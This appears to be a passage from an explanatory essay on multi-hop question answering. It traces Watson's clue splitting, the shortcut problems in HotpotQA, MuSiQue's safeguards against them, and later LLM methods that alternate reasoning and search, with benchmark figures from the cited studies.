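Some clues contain independent facts about the same answer. One asks for an old word for a mischievous child that can also mean a rogue. Watson can search for each meaning separately and prefer an answer that fits both, in this case "rapscallion". In nested clues, such as the question about the person who took over Chanel, Watson has to answer one part before the rest.

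The answer to one nested clue is a television series. The actor Daniel J. Travanti had played its future host in a 1983 film about a kidnapping. Watson first looks for the film and finds *Adam*. It puts the title into the clue, searches again and answers *America's Most Wanted* with a confidence of 0.96. It also tries to identify "this kidnapping", but its best answer is "children", with a confidence of only 0.1. Watson multiplies the confidence of the two steps and keeps its original answer if that scores higher, so a doubtful first step does little harm.

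Kalyanpur and colleagues tested the rules on 1,269 Final Jeopardy! clues, the difficult ones that end each game.

| Kind of splitting | Clues the rules applied to | Newly right | Newly wrong | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent facts | 598 | 10 | 2 | +0.6 points |
| Nested clues | 727 | 13 | 3 | +0.8 points |

Together the rules raised accuracy by 1.4 points, from about 51%, which meant 18 more right answers, the same number InSicht had gained on its German questions. Watson often did not need to split a clue, because one fact in it was enough to identify the answer. The rule for nested clues also failed to split some of them, such as one about the country of which Einstein was a citizen when he won the Nobel Prize. Watson is therefore good evidence that a system could interpret difficult questions, but much weaker evidence that it could chain answers.

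### The only animal in ten paragraphs

Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) built a larger test of chains, *HotpotQA*. They paid people to write questions about pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs, asked that each question require both paragraphs, and collected 112,779 questions. One asks for the earlier band of a musician who died shortly before the band Mother Love Bone released its album *Apple*. The paragraph on Mother Love Bone identifies him as Andrew Wood, and the other paragraph says that Wood had been the singer of Malfunkshun, which is the answer. As with Lagerfeld, the name that connects the two facts is not in the question.

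In the easier version of the test, a system receives the two relevant paragraphs mixed with eight others. In the harder version, it has to search the opening paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles. The table gives F-scores for Yang and colleagues' own system, based on the words its answers share with the correct answers.

| Kind of question | Ten paragraphs | All of Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Two paragraphs linked by a person or thing | 59 | 30 |
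| Comparison of two people or things | 55 | 51 |

Having to search for the articles halved the score on linked questions but hardly changed it on comparison questions, such as whether Michael Jordan or Kobe Bryant played for more teams. A comparison question usually contains both names, so one search can find both articles.

The scores on the easier version were a poor measure of chaining. Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, built a system that reads each paragraph separately and cannot combine them. It scored 67, while the best published system scored about 70. One question asks for the former name of the animal that a nature reserve in the Congo protects. A system is meant to find that the animal is the bonobo, and then that the bonobo used to be called the pygmy chimpanzee. But only one of the ten paragraphs is about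 an animal, so a system can look for a former name in that paragraph without using the one about the reserve.

Min and colleagues examined 100 of the linked questions and found that only 27 required two steps. In 35, the other paragraphs were too easy to rule out, as with the bonobo, and in 26, part of the question was enough to find the answer. Another eight needed only one fact, and four had faulty answers. Yang and colleagues had estimated that about 6% of the questions were single-step, but they classified questions by the reasoning they seemed to call for, while Min and colleagues also considered whether a system could use a shortcut. People could use the shortcuts too, and their scores fell only from 87 to 82 when the researchers withheld one of the two relevant paragraphs.

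A correct answer to a two-step question therefore shows that a system made an inference only if the system could not have reached the answer in one step from the text it was given. Harder distractors only partly solve this problem. When Min and colleagues chose paragraphs that fooled their system, its score fell to 47, but it recovered to 60 after training on similar paragraphs.

The shortcuts worked much less well on all of Wikipedia, where the same system scored 38. Giving it 500 paragraphs instead of ten raised the score by less than a point, but adding the two relevant paragraphs to those 500 raised it to 53. The search had often missed the article on bonobos because the word "bonobo" was not in the question.

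### How MuSiQue blocked the shortcuts

Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021), in *MuSiQue*, explain why a system has an incentive to skip steps. Suppose it answers each step correctly with probability *p*, and can guess the last step without the earlier ones with probability *r*. With *p* at 70%, about the level of the best TREC system, it would get through three steps only about a third of the time. If it can guess the last step 40% of the time, it does better by ignoring the rest. In a good test, guessing is less likely to succeed than completing all *k* steps:

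$$r < p^k$$

The researchers assembled long questions from short ones. The answer to "Who was the first President of Namibia?" is Sam Nujoma, and the answer to "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" is Hifikepunye Pohamba. Together they become "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" Before accepting such a pair, the researchers hid Nujoma's name in the second question and rejected the pair if trained models could still answer it. They also rejected pairs whose first question the models could answer without being given any text to read.

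They then mixed the relevant paragraphs with others that had been useful for similar questions, to make 20 in all. Their most important precaution was to keep the short questions and answers used for training out of the test. With a random division, a model that read only one paragraph scored 85, presumably because its training had included many of the short questions. On the finished test it scored 32, compared with 65 on HotpotQA.

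The best model in the study split each question and answered the parts in order. It scored 58 on questions with two steps, 48 with three and 28 with four. Another model, which answered each question in one go, scored about 42 regardless of the number of steps, as we would expect if it often skipped to the last step. Some shortcuts evidently remained, because only 79% of the later steps would have passed when the researchers repeated their check on the finished test.

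Giving the best model the correct way to split each question raised its score by 9.4 points, to about 59, while people scored 78. So splitting was only part of the difficulty, and the model also had to find the right answer to each part.

### Alternating between reasoning and searching

Large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text to continue a passage, made hand-written splitting rules unnecessary. Instead of planning every step in advance, a model can use what it has just found to decide what to search for next. Khot, Sabharwal and colleagues (2022), in *Interleaving Retrieval with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Multi-Step Questions*, describe one version of the method:

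1. The system searches with the question itself and adds the paragraphs it finds to the model's working text.
2. The model reads the question and the paragraphs and writes one sentence of reasoning.
3. The system searches with this sentence and adds the new paragraphs.
4. The model writes another sentence, using everything collected so far.
5. The last two steps repeat until the model states an answer or has written eight sentences. The model then answers the question from the collected paragraphs.

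*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar method in which the model writes its own search request after each thought. The table illustrates this method with an invented question, "In which country was the founder of the Norvik shipyard born?"

| Step | Reasoning the model writes | Search request | Text the search returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The founder's name is needed first | Norvik shipyard founder | "Marta Lind set up the Norvik shipyard in 1921." |
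| 2 | Marta Lind is the founder; her birthplace is needed next | Marta Lind born | "Marta Lind, the daughter of a sailmaker, was born in Turku." |
| 3 | Turku is in Finland, so the answer is Finland | None | – |

Unlike a typical TREC system, the model keeps Marta Lind's name in its working text and can use it in the second search. It has learned from other text that "set up" can mean "founded" and where Turku is, so it does not need a rule or an article to supply this information. The example therefore requires both chaining and background knowledge, which make up the fourth step on the scale.

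### Better searches or more of them?

A system that searches repeatedly also retrieves more text, which could improve its answers even if it never split the question. Khot and colleagues controlled for this by allowing at most 15 paragraphs in total, whether the system searched once with the original question or repeatedly with the model's sentences. They used a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 and 500 questions from each of four tests. The table shows the advantage of repeated searching in points.

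| Test | Relevant paragraphs found (recall) | Answers (F-score) |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | +11.3 | +7.1 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | +22.6 | +13.2 |
| MuSiQue | +12.5 | +7.1 |
| IIRC | +21.2 | No gain |

The gain came from basing each new search on something the model had just worked out. It did not come simply from reading more, since both versions had the same limit. More searches with the original question would not have helped either, because they would have returned paragraphs from the same ranked list. On IIRC, GPT-3 did about as well without any search, so it could probably answer many of the questions from its training.

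*RESIN* (2026) adds more recent evidence for this. It describes a system that splits a question and searches for each part. The system covered 89% of the required evidence when it took ten results for each part, but 42% when it searched once with the whole question. The paper cautions that the split version also had more results to work with. But the extra results probably don't explain most of the difference, because in another experiment on the same questions, the system still covered 70% with only one result for each part. That gave it fewer results than the single search, unless the questions had ten or more parts.

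Splitting a question helps less if the parts lack the right names. A search for "Where was she born?" is useless unless "she" is replaced with "Marta Lind". *Mitigating Lost-in-Retrieval Problems in Retrieval Augmented Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2025) reports that scores on MuSiQue fell by about 30% when the system no longer rewrote such questions. *Don't Lose Entities from Retrieval to Generation* (2026) reports that on HotpotQA it made little difference whether a system wrote all the parts in advance or filled in the names as it went. The paper attributes this to most HotpotQA questions having only two steps, though the shortcuts that Min and colleagues found may also contribute.

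### Which of the old limits remain?

Learned background knowledge removed much of the need for hand-written axioms. A developer no longer has to tell a program that a bishop has a profession or that a collapsed roof is damage. In Yao and colleagues' tests, Google's PaLM model gave exactly the right answer to 28.7% of HotpotQA questions without any search. But when PaLM reasoned from memory alone, invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the wrong answers they examined, compared with none when it alternated between reasoning and searching.

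A model can also know both facts and still fail to combine them. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) tested models on pairs of steps, such as going from a book to its author and from the author to a year of birth. Models sometimes got both steps right separately but failed to go directly from the book to the year. Working text helps because a model that has written down the author's name only has to take the second step. This removed the limit that stopped a TREC system from using Lagerfeld's name. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) builds on the idea by having a model answer the parts of MuSiQue questions in order, with each earlier answer filled in.

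Systems that searched repeatedly were no longer limited to what a single search could find, but they took longer. In *Dissecting Agentic RAG* (2026), splitting the question raised the time per question from 2.5 to 5.6 seconds. Two rounds of searching were enough for HotpotQA.

None of these changes stopped errors from accumulating from one step to the next. A model can correct a mistake by searching again, but in 2022 it often did not. PaLM scored 27.4% on HotpotQA when it alternated between reasoning and searching, and slightly more, 29.4%, when it reasoned from memory. In 47% of the wrong answers that Yao and colleagues examined, the reasoning had failed, sometimes because the model kept repeating the same reasoning steps and searches. Another 23% came from searches that returned nothing useful. The search tool was deliberately weak and showed only the first five sentences of an article.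 The best combination, which used a vote among answers from memory when the search failed, scored 35.1%.

Current systems attempt much longer searches. BrowseComp, a 2025 test, has questions about facts that are hard to find on the web. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) examined complete records of searches on BrowseComp and three similar tests. Systems that made fewer errors during these searches also answered more questions correctly. This fits the idea that errors accumulate, although harder questions could cause both more errors and more wrong answers.

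A system may answer wrongly because it fails to find the evidence or because it fails to use it, and only the first problem calls for a better search. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) separates the two with 830 questions and a fixed collection in which people have marked the relevant documents, much as NIST's assessors did for TREC. If a system retrieved enough evidence and still answered wrongly, it failed to use what it had found.

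*K-BrowseComp* (2026), a Korean version of the test, lists the kinds of mistakes models make on its questions. Some models misread tables and rankings. Others choose a candidate that meets only some of a question's conditions, as AskMSR did when it named the wrong governor of Alaska. Models also make mistakes in counting, ordering and date arithmetic.
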